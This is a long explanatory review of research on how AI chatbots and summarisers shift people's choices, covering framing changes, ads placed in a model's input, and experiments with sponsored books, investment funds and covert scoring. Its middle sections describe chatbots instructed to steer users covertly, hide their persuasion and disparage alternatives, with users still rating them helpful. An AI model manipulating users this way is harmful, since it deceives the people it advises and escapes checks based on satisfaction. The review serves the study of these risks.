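In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and counted a framing change whenever the two labels differed.

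Alessa and colleagues also checked whether summaries drew too heavily on the start of the original. They split each original into three equal parts and scored how similar the summary was to each part, with 1 as the closest possible match. A summary counted as favouring early material if it scored more than 0.05 higher on the first part than on the middle one. They call this "primacy bias", but it is a matter of emphasis and omission because it concerns which parts of a document reach the reader. If a model summarised the engineers' file on a flood plan this way, it might leave out a bridge closure on page 18.

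| Model | Framing change, reviews | Framing change, interviews | Favours early material, reviews | Favours early material, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

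The July 2025 preprint, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, reports average rates of 21.86% for framing changes and 5.94% for early material. The version published that December reports 26.42% and 10.12%. The whole increase comes from Qwen and Gemma, which Alessa and colleagues added after a reviewer asked why they were missing. They are the newest models in the table and have the highest rates for early material, so these results show no sign that the problem fades as models improve. But all six models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and the rates may not apply to those.

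Most of the framing changes were mild. The four models in the preprint switched the tone from positive to negative, or the reverse, in fewer than 1% of interviews and in 1.6% to 4.0% of reviews. The most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral, so the models toned down praise more often than they added it. In interviews, the tone changed both from neutral to negative and from negative to neutral.

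Some of the counted changes may be labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini's ratings matched customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 test reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of originals and 8% of summaries independently, it would report a change in about 15% of the pairs whose tone had stayed the same. Three of the models had roughly that rate of change on reviews. The real error is probably smaller, because a review and its summary share much of their content, so GPT-4o-mini would often make the same mistake on both. Labelling errors are less likely to explain the rates above 40%, but those rates come from interviews, and the accuracy check covered only product reviews.

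A change of label also doesn't always mean the summary is at fault. In one published example, a customer praises a Samsung tablet's apps and home screens, complains at length about its storage, and returns it. GPT-3.5's summary mentions the apps, the storage and the return. The labeller called the review neutral and the summary negative, but a shopper might well find the summary fair.

A conference reviewer objected that choosing what to stress can be reasonable editorial judgment, and that nobody had compared the models with human summarisers. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep the writer's verdict, but agreed that they couldn't say whether people would do better. The rates measure how often the tone shifts, and professional summarisers may shift it too.

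### What the changed summaries did to readers

For the published version, the team also had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of them, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

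Both the university and the paper's abstract describe people as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points (84% versus 52%). In relative terms, the summaries made people about 62% more likely to buy.

The purchases were hypothetical, and the researchers chose summaries that had turned neutral or negative reviews positive. According to the preprint, just under 4% of review summaries did that. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points and all other summaries had no effect, the average effect of reading a summary would be a little over one point. Summaries that toned down praise would presumably push some shoppers the other way. Some shoppers may therefore be badly misled even though the average effect is small.

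The 32-point gap also reflects more than slant, because a summary that makes an unhappy customer sound pleased misreports the review. That is closer to false advice than to a true but one-sided description. Each person also evidently judged several products, but the significance test for purchases seems to have treated every answer as coming from a different person. Doing so makes an estimate from 70 people look more precise than it is, though a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

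### Existing policies

A model can also favour one kind of option regardless of the document it is given. Researchers at the University of Waterloo tested models for status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. They wrote more than 7,500 questions about cars, recipes, home heating and climate-related policy, and asked each one to at least six of 11 models, for a total of nearly 55,000 prompts. The university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that the bias was clearest in policy. The models said yes to proceeding with a plan 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. The researchers measured only the models' answers, not anyone's decisions.

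Some preference for an existing policy is reasonable, because ending it costs money and it has presumably survived some scrutiny. The 36-point gap shows that being in place makes a large difference, but it doesn't show that 70% is too high or that 34% is too low.

The models may also have been agreeing with the user rather than the policy, because an existing plan is usually one the user's own side chose. A test in which a new mayor asks about a scheme she had campaigned against would separate the two explanations. Models that still backed the scheme would be favouring the status quo, while models that opposed it would be favouring the user.

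Research on moral dilemmas suggests a similar slant. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. The models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could change their advice. This tendency can't explain the Waterloo result by itself, because it would lower the approval rate for both old and new plans.

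On the car questions, models recommended an electric car more often to users who said they lived in Norway, where most people already buy them, than to users in Canada. But in both countries they recommended electric cars less often than people there buy them, so a preference for the status quo doesn't quite explain the pattern. The gap may come from older training text, written when fewer people drove electric cars. Sales are an imperfect yardstick, though, because people who ask a chatbot may differ from people who buy cars.

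In the crisis-line experiment, a direct recommendation could shift clinicians' choices by about 25 percentage points. If a model's "yes" moved council members as much, hearing "yes" 36 points more often would raise the adoption of existing plans over new ones by about 9 points (0.36 × 25). This is a rough guess because it combines two very different settings. But the effect would favor existing plans in every city that asked the model, whereas the leanings of many separate human advisers would partly cancel out.

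### Familiar brands

Models also seem to favour well-known products. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, describes a *Nature Health* study in which five models chose between drug products with the same active ingredient. The models overwhelmingly picked familiar brands. Their choices often differed from what doctors prescribe and, in a simulation, substantially raised the cost of the medicines.

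If two products work equally well, the more expensive one is a dominated option. But doctors sometimes have reasons to avoid switching a patient between versions of a drug, so choosing a brand-name drug isn't always a mistake. The researchers studied the models' answers and simulated the costs.

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) measured real purchases. They gave 265 people a 15-euro budget to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. They randomly assigned each person to use ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT told to steer people towards more expensive items.

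People who used any of the chatbots spent more than people who used search. The increase was largest, at just over one euro, for the chatbot told to steer shoppers, and smaller for the ordinary chatbots. Items bought with a chatbot had about the same Amazon ratings as items bought through search. Star ratings are a crude measure of quality, but there is no evidence in them that people got better products for the extra money.

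Zac and Gal attribute the higher spending partly to wording and partly to the brands that people saw. The evidence on wording comes from conversations with the steering version, which used slightly warmer and more emotional language. For the ordinary chatbots, brands are the better explanation. Chatbots tend to list established brands first, which often charge more for the name, whereas Amazon's search tends to list best sellers first. In large simulations, a handful of these established brands took most of the top places.

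If that explanation is right, the ordinary chatbots influenced people mainly by leaving out options, such as a cheaper shirt. The experiment can't confirm this because it randomly assigned which tool people used, but not which brands they saw. Chatbot users also found the task harder than search users did, so they may just have stopped comparing shirts sooner. They trusted their tool less too, but it evidently still influenced them.

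### An advertisement in the prompt

Something a model has read may make it favour an option, even if the text doesn't tell it what to recommend. *Ad-verse Effects*, a paper by Mahmud Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested this with drug advertisements. Shryock (2026) describes the experiment in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*. The researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each case appeared either alone or straight after a real, clearly labelled advertisement for one of the possible treatments. The patient and the list of treatments stayed the same.

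Across 258,559 responses, models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it, an odds ratio of about 1.7. The average hides wide differences. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a report on a French medical site, gives the results by developer:

- The three Gemini models each shifted by more than 20 percentage points.
- OpenAI's models shifted by between 3 and 18 points.
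- The three most advanced Claude models in the test, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, showed no clear effect.

In four combinations of model and case, the advertised drug's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a treatment for heart failure. All the models were versions available in February 2026, so the ranking of developers may have changed since.

The advertisements mostly changed which of several acceptable drugs a model recommended. They didn't clearly make models recommend unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. That limits the harm to any one patient, but it also means a doctor checking the answer for mistakes would usually find none.

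Readers would also get little warning from the text. When models explained their choice in their own words, only 29.9% of the explanations mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence models expressed in their answers didn't change. Explanations that favoured the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other explanations. Part of that difference is unsurprising, because an argument for a drug and an advertisement for it will both list its merits.

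A model probably had little reason to take the advertisement into account. These were established drugs, and an advertisement mainly adds the fact that a company paid for it, which isn't evidence of what suits the patient. The advertisement might have deserved some weight if it contained a relevant fact that was new to the model.

Omar and colleagues didn't study whether the shift affected patients or prescriptions. They tested a single advertisement, placed directly in the text the model read, and asked one question per conversation. An advertisement that appears on the user's screen but not in the model's input couldn't have this effect. But sales material can easily enter the input in other ways. A city's file on flood protection might well include a flood-wall manufacturer's brochure, which the model would read along with the engineers' reports.

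### What households did with the advice

Whether people act on advice that a model leans towards unprompted is clearest for money. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, ran a preregistered experiment with about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. They randomly assigned people to four groups:

- One group learned what inflation had recently been.
- Another talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving.
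- A third group got both the inflation figures and the conversation.
- The control group got neither.

Most people asked about their own household budget, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back.

Gorodnichenko and Heil measured how spending responds to a change in inflation beliefs, with and without advice. For the response without advice, they compared people who only learned the inflation figures with the control group. For the response with advice, they compared people who got both the figures and a conversation with people who only had the conversation. They found that the advice changed how both actual spending and spending plans responded.

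The conversation affected what people did, but they remained about as uncertain about inflation as before, explained it in much the same way, and had the same grasp of economic concepts.

It is less clear that the advice to cut back was slanted. Someone who expects prices to rise has a reason to buy a car now, before it costs more, and a reason to save, because the weekly shopping will take a larger share of her income. An assistant that mostly mentions the second reason favours saving. But people who bring up their household budget may be looking for ways to save, so the assistant may have been answering their question. No group received deliberately balanced advice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the lean towards thrift from the effect of the rest of the conversation.

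*AI Financial Advice* tries to separate the model's slant from the effect of what users ask. A representative sample of people wrote their own requests for advice on spending and investing, and GPT-5.2 answered them. Its advice on how much to put into shares differed between men and women. About two-thirds of that difference came from differences in what men and women wrote, and about one-third came from labels stating the user's gender. The researchers simulated the results of following the advice but didn't observe anyone following it.

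An unprompted lean can also help people. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, used trading records from an American investment platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. After investors began using it, they shifted 7.6 percentage points from individual shares to index funds, which spread money across many companies. On average, this shift reduced the yearly return investors gave up through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points, and by 1.01 points for those who had been least diversified.

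These were real trades with people's own money, but the investors chose when to start using the assistant. Baldinger compared people who started at different times, which removes fixed differences between them. The comparison doesn't rule out that some investors started using the assistant just when they had decided to tidy up their portfolios, and would have bought index funds anyway.

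## How far can an AI adviser with a hidden aim move people's choices?

In the two largest experiments, instructing a language model to favour an option moved people's choices towards it by between 14 and 34 percentage points. The model could combine wording, emphasis and omission, and it could also argue openly or make things up. The experiments therefore suggest how large the total effect can be, but they don't show how much of it a slanted but true plan would produce.

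### Choosing what to reveal and how to frame it

The effects of separate persuasion techniques don't simply add up. The model by Dütting, Hossain and colleagues helps explain why. In it, framing sets the reader's starting belief, and selected information then updates that belief.

Suppose 30 of every 100 flood plans submitted to a council are sound. A council member adopts a plan only if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be sound, so without advice she adopts none. Her AI adviser can identify the sound plans, but its aim is to get her to adopt as many plans as possible, sound or not. It follows a fixed rule about which plans to recommend, and she knows the rule.

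An adviser that recommends only the sound plans gets 30 adopted. It gets more adopted if it also recommends some unsound ones. Write *μ* for her starting belief that a plan is sound and *q* for the share of unsound plans that the adviser recommends along with all the sound ones. When she sees a recommendation, the chance that the plan is sound is

*μ* / (*μ* + (1 − *μ*) × *q*)

The adviser can raise *q* until the chance that a recommended plan is sound falls to 50%. With *μ* at 0.3, that happens when *q* is 3/7, which means recommending 30 of the 70 unsound plans along with all 30 sound ones. She then adopts all 60, knowing that half are unsound.

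Suppose the adviser also describes the plans in a way that raises her starting belief to 40%. This framing alone wouldn't lead her to adopt a plan, because 40% is still below her threshold. But *q* can now rise to 2/3, so the adviser recommends about 47 of the 70 unsound plans. She adopts 77 plans and believes half are sound, when only 39% are.

In this example, an experiment that tested only framing would have found no effect, even though framing adds 17 adoptions when the adviser also chooses what to recommend. Adding up the separate effects of framing, order and omission could therefore greatly underestimate their combined effect. It could also overestimate it, because each reader can adopt plan A only once, however many of these techniques favour it.

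The example assumes that the reader knows the adviser's rule, but people who use chatbots rarely do. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI that tilts its answers towards what the reader would like to believe. In the model, readers who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, while readers who expect it correct for it but still learn less than they would from a straight answer, because the AI's messages follow the facts less closely.

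### Sponsored e-books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran an e-book experiment with five groups. In two groups, sponsored books came first but were not otherwise favoured, which had little effect. In the other three, the researchers also instructed the chatbot to steer people towards those books.

2,012 people chose from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with about 400 people in each group. Researchers randomly designated one book in five as "sponsored". Each person in a chat group talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

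| Group | Chose a sponsored book (95% confidence interval) | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% (18.3 to 26.5) | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% (22.5 to 31.2) | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% (56.4 to 65.9) | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% (50.6 to 60.4) | 35.1% |
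| Chat with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% (35.9 to 45.5) | 9.5% |

The comparison between the second and third groups is the most informative. Both groups used the same chat window and saw sponsored books first, so the 34.4-point difference comes from what the model did once it was instructed to persuade. If nobody moved away from a sponsored book, the model led nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book to choose a sponsored one.

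The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, but this could be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The model wrote almost the same way as before, so any reduction would have to come from readers being more sceptical.

When the model hid its persuasion, people chose the favoured book 20.5 percentage points less often than when it did not, but still 13.8 points more often than with neutral descriptions. Of the groups in the experiment, this one is the most like readers of a slanted plan, because the model had to favour a book without appearing to. The 13.8-point increase is about as large as the effect in the coffee and hotel experiments.

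Salvi and colleagues ran the last two groups about two weeks after the first three. Comparisons between the rounds are therefore valid only if both attracted similar people, which is likely, since both recruited participants in the same way.

### How the chatbots sold the books

To find out which tactics the models had used, Salvi and colleagues had three other models label every description in the persuasion groups. They then compared how often each tactic appeared for sponsored books and for other books.

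| Tactic | Gap when persuading openly | Gap when hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Linking a sponsored book to the reader's own tastes | 65 points | 33 points |
| Adding caveats or warnings to the other books | 55 points | 38 points |
| Giving the other books a flat, minimal description | 42 points | 8 points |

Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average, or 29 words longer when the model was hiding its aim. In the group with neutral descriptions, the language barely differed between sponsored books and others.

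Most of this is emphasis. A warning that a novel starts slowly may be true, but an adviser can slant its recommendations by giving such warnings about some books and not others. Similarly, a text about the flood plans could describe plan A accurately and list every doubt about plan B. A reviewer who checked only the description of plan A would find nothing wrong.

The chatbots rarely made claims that contradicted the catalogue, though such claims were 3 points more common for sponsored books. When the chatbots persuaded openly, they also made claims about a book's critical reception or cultural importance that could not be checked against the catalogue, and these were 43 points more common for sponsored books. Some of these claims may have been correct, since the models' training data probably included information about many of the titles.

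Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model cast more doubt on the other books or described them more flatly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models influenced readers more by running down the alternatives than by praising the sponsored books. The evidence for this conclusion is weak because nearly every sponsored book got lavish praise, which left hardly any conversations without it for comparison. The models also chose their tactics during each conversation, and may have criticised the alternatives more when a reader was already losing interest in them.

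### What people noticed, and what they did once they knew

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% did when it hid its aim. Most of the books these people named as favoured were sponsored (80.1% and 68.0%, respectively), so the main difficulty was suspecting bias at all.

Even with labels on the screen, the average detection score was only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have read "Sponsored" as a fact about the book without applying it to the chatbot's advice.

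After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take $1 instead. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across the groups, with no significant difference between them. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, 3.2 points in the neutral chat group and 1.2 points in the search engine group, where the drop was not significant.

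Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. They may be right, but about two-thirds of participants had preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so most evidently didn't care much about the book they had chosen, with or without persuasion.

The second offer also didn't let anyone swap the book for another, so people who regretted being steered but still wanted something to read had no way to show it. The 5-point fall therefore doesn't measure how many people would have chosen a different book had they known about the sponsorship.

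### A fund that is worse whatever happens

Because the sponsored books were a random selection, people who followed the chatbot may have ended up with a book just as good as the one they would have picked alone. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice with a right answer. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index and differed only in their fees:

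- Fund A charged 2 units on each payment and 9% of the final value.
- Fund B charged 6 units on each payment and 3% of the final value.

If *x* is the payment per period, the investor ends up with

(*x* − charge per payment) × (1 − percentage fee) × growth

Both funds grow at the same rate, so the one that leaves more of each payment before growth is better however the index performs. With payments of 100, fund A leaves 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units and fund B leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.2. With payments of 45, fund A leaves 39.1 and fund B leaves 37.8. The funds are equal only when the payment is about 66.7, so for any whole-number payment one of them is a dominated option.

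The study had 3,700 participants. Of these, 2,300 were investors, and the rest acted as human advisers or stood in for a bank. Some investors got no advice. Others talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, a small model. Greubel and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random, but hadn't suggested any arguments or tactics. They didn't tell investors about this instruction.

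| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, described neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, described as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without any advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutrally described chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points or cut it by 29.3, depending only on its instructions. The effect didn't require a long conversation, since investors most commonly sent a single message.

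Lack of ability doesn't explain the chatbot's errors. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model to identify the better fund in 1,000 test cases, it got 99% of them right.

Telling investors about a conflict of interest made no detectable difference. In the bank version, they knew that a participant representing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on which fund the investor chose. But they didn't know which fund would earn the bonus, so they couldn't tell which way to correct the advice. Telling them that the bank earned more if they chose fund A, for example, might have worked better. The result is also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the disclosure could have protected up to about 9 in every 100 investors.

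Doing well without help didn't protect people either. Fund B was better for investors with payments of at least 67, and 87.7% of them chose it on their own. Only 48.4% did when the neutrally described chatbot promoted fund A.

However, that 87.7% probably overstates how well these investors understood the choice. Among people with smaller payments, for whom fund A was better, 71.9% of those without advice also picked fund B. Many investors in both groups may have just chosen the lower fee, 3% rather than 9%, a rule that happens to be right for large payments. If so, the chatbot was persuading people to drop a rule of thumb, which is easier than persuading them to drop a calculation.

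The same weakness helped investors when the advice was good. In the group with smaller payments, the share choosing the better fund rose from 28.1% to 74.4% when the neutrally described chatbot promoted it. Investors seemed only slightly aware of which advice had served them well, rating their satisfaction with that chatbot at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

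### A hidden score for the wrong answer

In an experiment with 233 people, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave their AI advisers a more explicit reason to mislead (*Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*, *PNAS*, September 2026). The advisers' instructions awarded them 100 points if the user ended up favouring a particular poor option, 50 for another poor option and nothing for the best one (Nonalgorithmic, *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful*, 2026).

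Participants considered financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three poor ones. The poor purchases included a product with exaggerated marketing and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. The poor responses to emotional problems included avoidance and self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked with an adviser for at least ten turns, then rated the options again.

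One adviser was neutral, one had the hidden aim, and one had the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. The odds ratios below compare the other two with the neutral adviser on whether people rated the hidden option above the best one.

| Adviser | Odds ratio, financial | Odds ratio, emotional | Called it helpful, financial | Called it helpful, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 97.5% | 87.2% |
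| Hidden aim | 5.24 | 5.52 | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 7.96 | 5.71 | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The largest shift in preferences was 38 percentage points for financial decisions, compared with 20 points for emotional decisions. The odds ratios for the plain hidden aim were nearly the same in both, so this gap doesn't show that people are only half as easy to steer on emotional matters. It may only mean that fewer people were drawn to the poor options in the emotional scenarios to begin with.

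*HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026), The Standard's newspaper report on the experiment, overstates the effect by presenting the odds ratios as people choosing badly "five to eight times more often".

The list of psychological tactics didn't reliably add to the effect. The experiment averaged fewer than 80 people per adviser, so it could have missed a moderate benefit, but the hidden aim was clearly enough to move choices by itself. In the fund experiment, a one-sided instruction without any tactics also moved choices by more than 20 points in either direction. Anyone who can write a chatbot's instructions can therefore steer its users without knowing any psychology.

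Most people still called the misleading advisers helpful, though some said without being asked that they suspected an ulterior motive. In the emotional scenarios, the adviser given only a hidden aim scored almost the same as the neutral one. A company that judged its assistant by user satisfaction would have had little reason to investigate.

The experiment measured ratings of imaginary decisions. The advisers also had a personality profile of each user, which few real assistants would have in that form. At least one of the poor options was a product that doesn't exist, so promoting it meant giving false advice.

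### AI and human persuaders

People with a financial motive can also steer others, though less effectively than the chatbots in the fund experiment. Greubel and colleagues paid lay advisers £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they had to promote. Investors made good choices 9.9 points more often with the bank's chatbot than with these advisers when the chatbot promoted the better fund, and 13.6 points less often when it promoted the worse one.

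The chatbots' advantage over professionals is uncertain. In a smaller exploratory test, 200 people who worked as financial advisers gave the advice. Good choices fell to 38.4% when the advisers promoted the worse fund, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbots combined, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbots did somewhat better at promoting the good fund, with 88.6% against 82.2%, but the evidence for that difference was also weak.

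It isn't clear why the chatbots beat the lay advisers. Investors sent about as many messages to a person as to a chatbot, and both kinds of adviser mostly talked about fees. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was from 1 to 9, without telling it who had written the advice. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the people 4.73, and this difference accounted statistically for much of the chatbots' advantage.

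GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbots' side of those conversations, so its scores may reflect a bias toward its own style. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results, which makes that less likely. But a high persuasiveness score mostly restates the finding, since it doesn't identify what made the advice convincing.

Investors may also have trusted the advice more because it came from an AI. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Christoph Merkle in which people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. To separate the effect of the source's name from the effect of the advice itself, an experiment would have to show people the same advice labelled as coming from an AI and as coming from a professional.

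The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) covers persuasion more broadly and finds that AI systems can beat human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. The institute, part of the British government, has run dozens of studies of AI influence with more than 80,000 participants. However, changing people's views is easier than changing their decisions, because telling a researcher that you now agree has no consequences.

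In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people decided about a real donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Donation decisions didn't differ between the groups, although participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots offered more facts and recommendations.

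The results may differ from those of the other experiments because the chatbots had no assigned side. If a chatbot encourages some people to give and others to hold back, the group average can stay the same even though many people have changed their minds. People may also have firmer views about giving money away than about index funds.

### How far the results carry over

Very little was at stake in any of the three steering experiments. The fund experiment paid real money, but based on the fees, choosing the worse fund cost an investor who put in the full 100 units only about 6 pence on average, and nobody's expected loss exceeded about 9 pence. A council choosing between plans that cost 40 million and 55 million has far more reason to check the figures.

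High stakes don't guarantee that people will check, though. Greubel and colleagues point to research on India's life insurance market, where agents working for commission recommended policies that were strictly worse than others to customers deciding about their own savings. Those agents were human, but the chatbots in the fund experiment were at least as persuasive as the people.

Participants also had fewer ways to check the advice than a council would. Salvi and colleagues asked people not to look up the books online, and nobody in their study could ask a friend who had read one. A council member can call the engineer, and a colleague who prefers plan B will readily point out what the text covers too briefly.

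Unfamiliar options probably made steering easier, but people who knew the subject could still be steered. The e-book readers knew their own tastes well, but the persuasive chatbot could use those tastes to present a sponsored book as just what the reader had asked for. A text that presents plan A's eight-month closure as necessary to secure the bridge for 20 years might similarly steer a member who cares most about keeping the bridge open.

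This kind of tailoring depends on a conversation. A plan sent to the whole council can't match its emphasis to each reader because everyone gets the same text, but an assistant can adjust its emphasis for each member who asks it to explain the plan.

Each of the three experiments also lasted a single session. Over months, people might learn to give less weight to advice from an assistant that always favours the same supplier, or they might come to trust it and stop checking.

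In March, Google DeepMind (2026), which builds AI systems, published findings on whether people could misuse AI to change others' thoughts and behaviour in negative and deceptive ways. It too warned that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world, and it released its materials so that others can repeat the studies.

The largest uncertainty in applying these results to true but slanted plans is how much of the effect came from false statements. None of the three experiments limited the chatbot to true statements. Greubel and colleagues sorted the chatbot's arguments by topic, such as fees or risk, which doesn't show how many were accurate. A chatbot promoting fund B to someone with small payments could truthfully stress that the fund charges 3% instead of 9%, or falsely claim that its total cost is lower.

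The best available estimate for the effect of a slant that readers are unlikely to spot is about 14 points, from the concealed e-book group. An effect of that size would raise the share of a council choosing plan A from 40% to 54%, enough to change the result of a vote. Even this estimate may partly reflect invented praise, and it comes from a chat about novels.

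## Are experts less affected than other readers?

Experts seem to be better than other readers at rejecting wrong advice on tasks they do well. There is less evidence that they can resist the influence of wording. When researchers described the same true facts in different ways, doctors' answers usually shifted about as much as those of patients or students.

### One cancer, two descriptions

The best-known comparison comes from *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic illnesses to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some people read how many of every 100 patients survive each treatment, and others read how many die.

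| Out of 100 patients | Surgery: alive / dead | Radiation: alive / dead |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 |
| After one year | 68 / 32 | 77 / 23 |
| After five years | 34 / 66 | 22 / 78 |

Surgery carries a 10% risk of early death, but it leaves 12 more patients in every 100 alive after five years than radiation does. Tversky and Kahneman report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that 18% of people chose radiation after reading the survival figures and 44% after reading the mortality figures. Their explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

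The wording shifted choices in the same direction in all three groups, and the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients. According to *Puzzle*, a statistics teaching page, 84% of the doctors (it calls them surgeons) chose surgery under the survival wording and 50% under the mortality wording. That shift of 34 percentage points is larger than the 26-point shift for all three groups combined, though the difference may be due to chance.

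Medical knowledge may have helped little because the choice had no correct answer. A physician knows better than a patient what an operation involves, but that knowledge doesn't determine whether 12 more survivors after five years are worth 10 early deaths. The council has the same difficulty when it weighs a saving of 15 million against a higher chance of failure.

### Did people misread the numbers?

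Part of the shift may have come from bad arithmetic. In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) gave the lung cancer problem to 50 medical students, 50 statistics students and 50 students of other subjects in Milan. They found that 81.3% chose surgery under the survival wording and 20.0% under the mortality wording. Macchi and Zulato put the corresponding shares in the original experiment at 75% and 58%, apparently by averaging over several versions of the questionnaire.

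The wording had a significant effect in each group of students. The effect was strongest among the statistics students and weakest among the medical students, but groups of 50 are too small to rank with any confidence.

Several students who read the mortality version thought the numbers were wrong. The deaths are running totals, so the 32 patients who have died after a year include the 10 who died during treatment. Some students added the totals together and got 108 deaths among 100 surgery patients (10 + 32 + 66). The same mistake gives 101 deaths for radiation, which makes radiation look safer.

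In a second experiment, with 180 students, Macchi and Zulato listed only the new deaths in each period ("22 more", "34 more"), and the framing effect disappeared. This is good evidence that confusion contributed to the original result, although two earlier attempts to avoid running totals gave conflicting results on whether the effect survives. But if confusion was the cause, training in statistics didn't prevent it.

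### The same drug described in four ways

A later survey in Geneva didn't use running totals, so they can't explain its results. Doctors and recently hospitalised patients read about an imaginary trial in which 4% of patients died on a new drug and 6% on an old one. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four descriptions of the trial. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) reports how many people in each group rated the new drug as more effective.

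| Description | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| 96% survive on the new drug, 94% on the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| 4% die on the new drug, 6% on the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| The new drug reduces deaths by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All of the above | 69.8% | 71.2% |

Replacing survival with mortality changed only the wording but raised the share by about 16 points among doctors and 15 among patients. None of the differences between doctors and patients was significant. The researchers had expected doctors to work out the death rate from the survival rate, which takes one subtraction.

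The "by a third" description also omits the underlying death rates. Deaths could have fallen from 60% to 40%, or from 6 in a million to 4 in a million. Doctors learn this distinction, and the researchers had expected them to be harder to convince without the rates. Almost all of the doctors still rated the new drug as more effective, which was correct. Their answers give no sign that they were more suspicious than patients of a true description with an important number missing.

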